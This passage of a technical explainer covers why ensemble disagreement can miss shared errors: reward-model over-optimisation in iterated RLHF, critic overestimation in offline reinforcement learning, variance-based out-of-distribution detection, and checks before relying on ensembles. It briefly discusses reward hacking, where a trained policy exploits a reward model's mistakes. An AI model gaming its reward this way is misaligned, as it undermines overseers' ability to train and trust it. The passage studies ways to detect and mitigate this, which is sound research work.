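New data can help in cases where an ensemble cannot. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased over repeated rounds of training the reward model and optimising the language model, though the gains began to level off after three rounds.

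### Value estimates for untried actions

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with actions that an agent has never tried. Networks called critics estimate each action's value, which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it, and the agent uses these estimates to choose actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the critics learn from a fixed record of past actions, and the agent cannot test new ones.

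The training target for the value of a recorded action is

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and Q is the critic's estimate for the next situation s′ and the action a′ that the agent would now choose there. The agent chooses a′ because its estimate is high, even if the record contains no example of it. Suppose that the true value of a′ is 0, the critic's estimate is 10, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 9.9 too high, and the critic learns this error as if it were data. A classifier's mistake on an unfamiliar image affects only that image, but here a mistake about an untried action spreads to the recorded ones.

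A common defence against overestimation is to train several critics and use their lowest estimate. If two critics estimate the value of an untried action at 10 and 1, the estimate used is 1. If both overestimate it, at 10 and 9.5, the estimate used is 9.5 and almost all of the error remains. An and colleagues (2021) found that using the lowest estimate works well in offline learning if the ensemble is large enough. Their ensembles could be about ten times smaller if training also made the critics' estimates change differently as the action changed.

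This helps because critics that agree on a recorded action will disagree on nearby actions if their slopes differ. Close to the recorded action, a critic's estimate changes roughly in proportion to the change in the action. If two critics agree there and have slopes of 3 and −1, a step of 1 makes their estimates differ by 4. If both slopes are 3, the estimates still agree after the step, and the agent has no warning that both may be too high. For the exploring agents that randomised priors are meant to help, agreement instead discourages trying new actions.

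Some recent methods still treat low disagreement as a sign of safety. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, train a robot's controller in simulation and calculate the variance across its critics on a small set of data from the real environment. If the variance is above a threshold, they widen the range of simulated conditions, such as the robot's mass, and train further. Once the variance falls below it, they consider the controller ready to use. They report that the method reliably detects unfamiliar conditions on standard simulated tasks and a four-legged robot.

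One method penalises each critic for matching its own training target in unfamiliar conditions, in order to increase the variance there. This doesn't directly make the critics differ from each other. If two critics both have a target of 5 and both move to 9, the penalty falls, but the variance stays at zero.

Danesh and colleagues also argue that any change in the physics must change the true values by at least a proportional amount, which would then show up in the variance. But their stated assumptions set only a maximum on how fast rewards and outcomes can change, with no minimum. If every action earned the same reward, for example, changing the physics would have no effect on the values. Even a large change in the true values would not guarantee that the critics disagree.

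*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly measures an agent's uncertainty as the standard deviation of several value estimates. A discount based only on this measure disappears when the estimates agree, even if they are wrong.

### Checks before relying on an ensemble

Reporting member uncertainty and disagreement separately helps identify inputs on which all members are uncertain but agree, since only member uncertainty reveals these cases. It also helps when disagreement is the only measure that works, as in the long-range El Niño forecasts. In regression, reporting the two separately requires members that also predict a variance. Neither measure can detect a confident mistake that all members make.

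Testing on shifts of increasing severity catches an alarm that works on mild shifts but fails on larger ones. In the carbon study, a test limited to 10% compression and stretching would have missed this failure in graphene and graphite. For reward models, the number of candidate answers or training steps can measure severity. Such tests miss kinds of shift that their designer did not include. For example, testing the age-estimating network only on blur would have given the wrong impression of how it handles impulse noise.

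Comparing predictions with the OCS detects reversion, even in squared-error ensembles whose predictions look ordinary and agree closely. It needs only the training labels. Suppose the labels have a mean of 50 and predictions on familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 9. If predictions on a new batch cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the members have probably reverted, unless the new cases are in fact alike. A single prediction of 50 is much weaker evidence, because 50 is also the right answer for many familiar inputs. The comparison misses cases where the members agree on some other value, as the graph networks did on road speeds.

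A measure of distance from the training data can catch unfamiliar inputs even when the ensemble members agree on them. It misses unfamiliar inputs that the network represents much like its training data, and it can flag inputs that the model handles well. The penalty that helped Coste and colleagues is related, but it measures distance from the original language model, whose answers may themselves differ from those in the reward model's training data.

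Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement may also conflict as warning signs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a language model and found that three reward models disagreed most about the version whose answers were closest to their training data. This is weak evidence, because three conditions fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the paper's explanation partly contradicts its measurements.

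All four checks can miss a confident mistake that the members share on a familiar-looking input. Finding such mistakes requires correct labels for some cases from the new population. With 200 labelled cases and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. This accuracy estimate applies to the population as a whole and doesn't identify which predictions for unlabelled cases are wrong.

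Judging answers with another model is less reliable than comparing them with correct answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they used an evaluator that had never seen their reward models' preference data than when they used one trained on the same data. Guarantees about the worst errors that a search could exploit are even harder to obtain. Afrin and Shihab derived one that uses outside measurements of quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.
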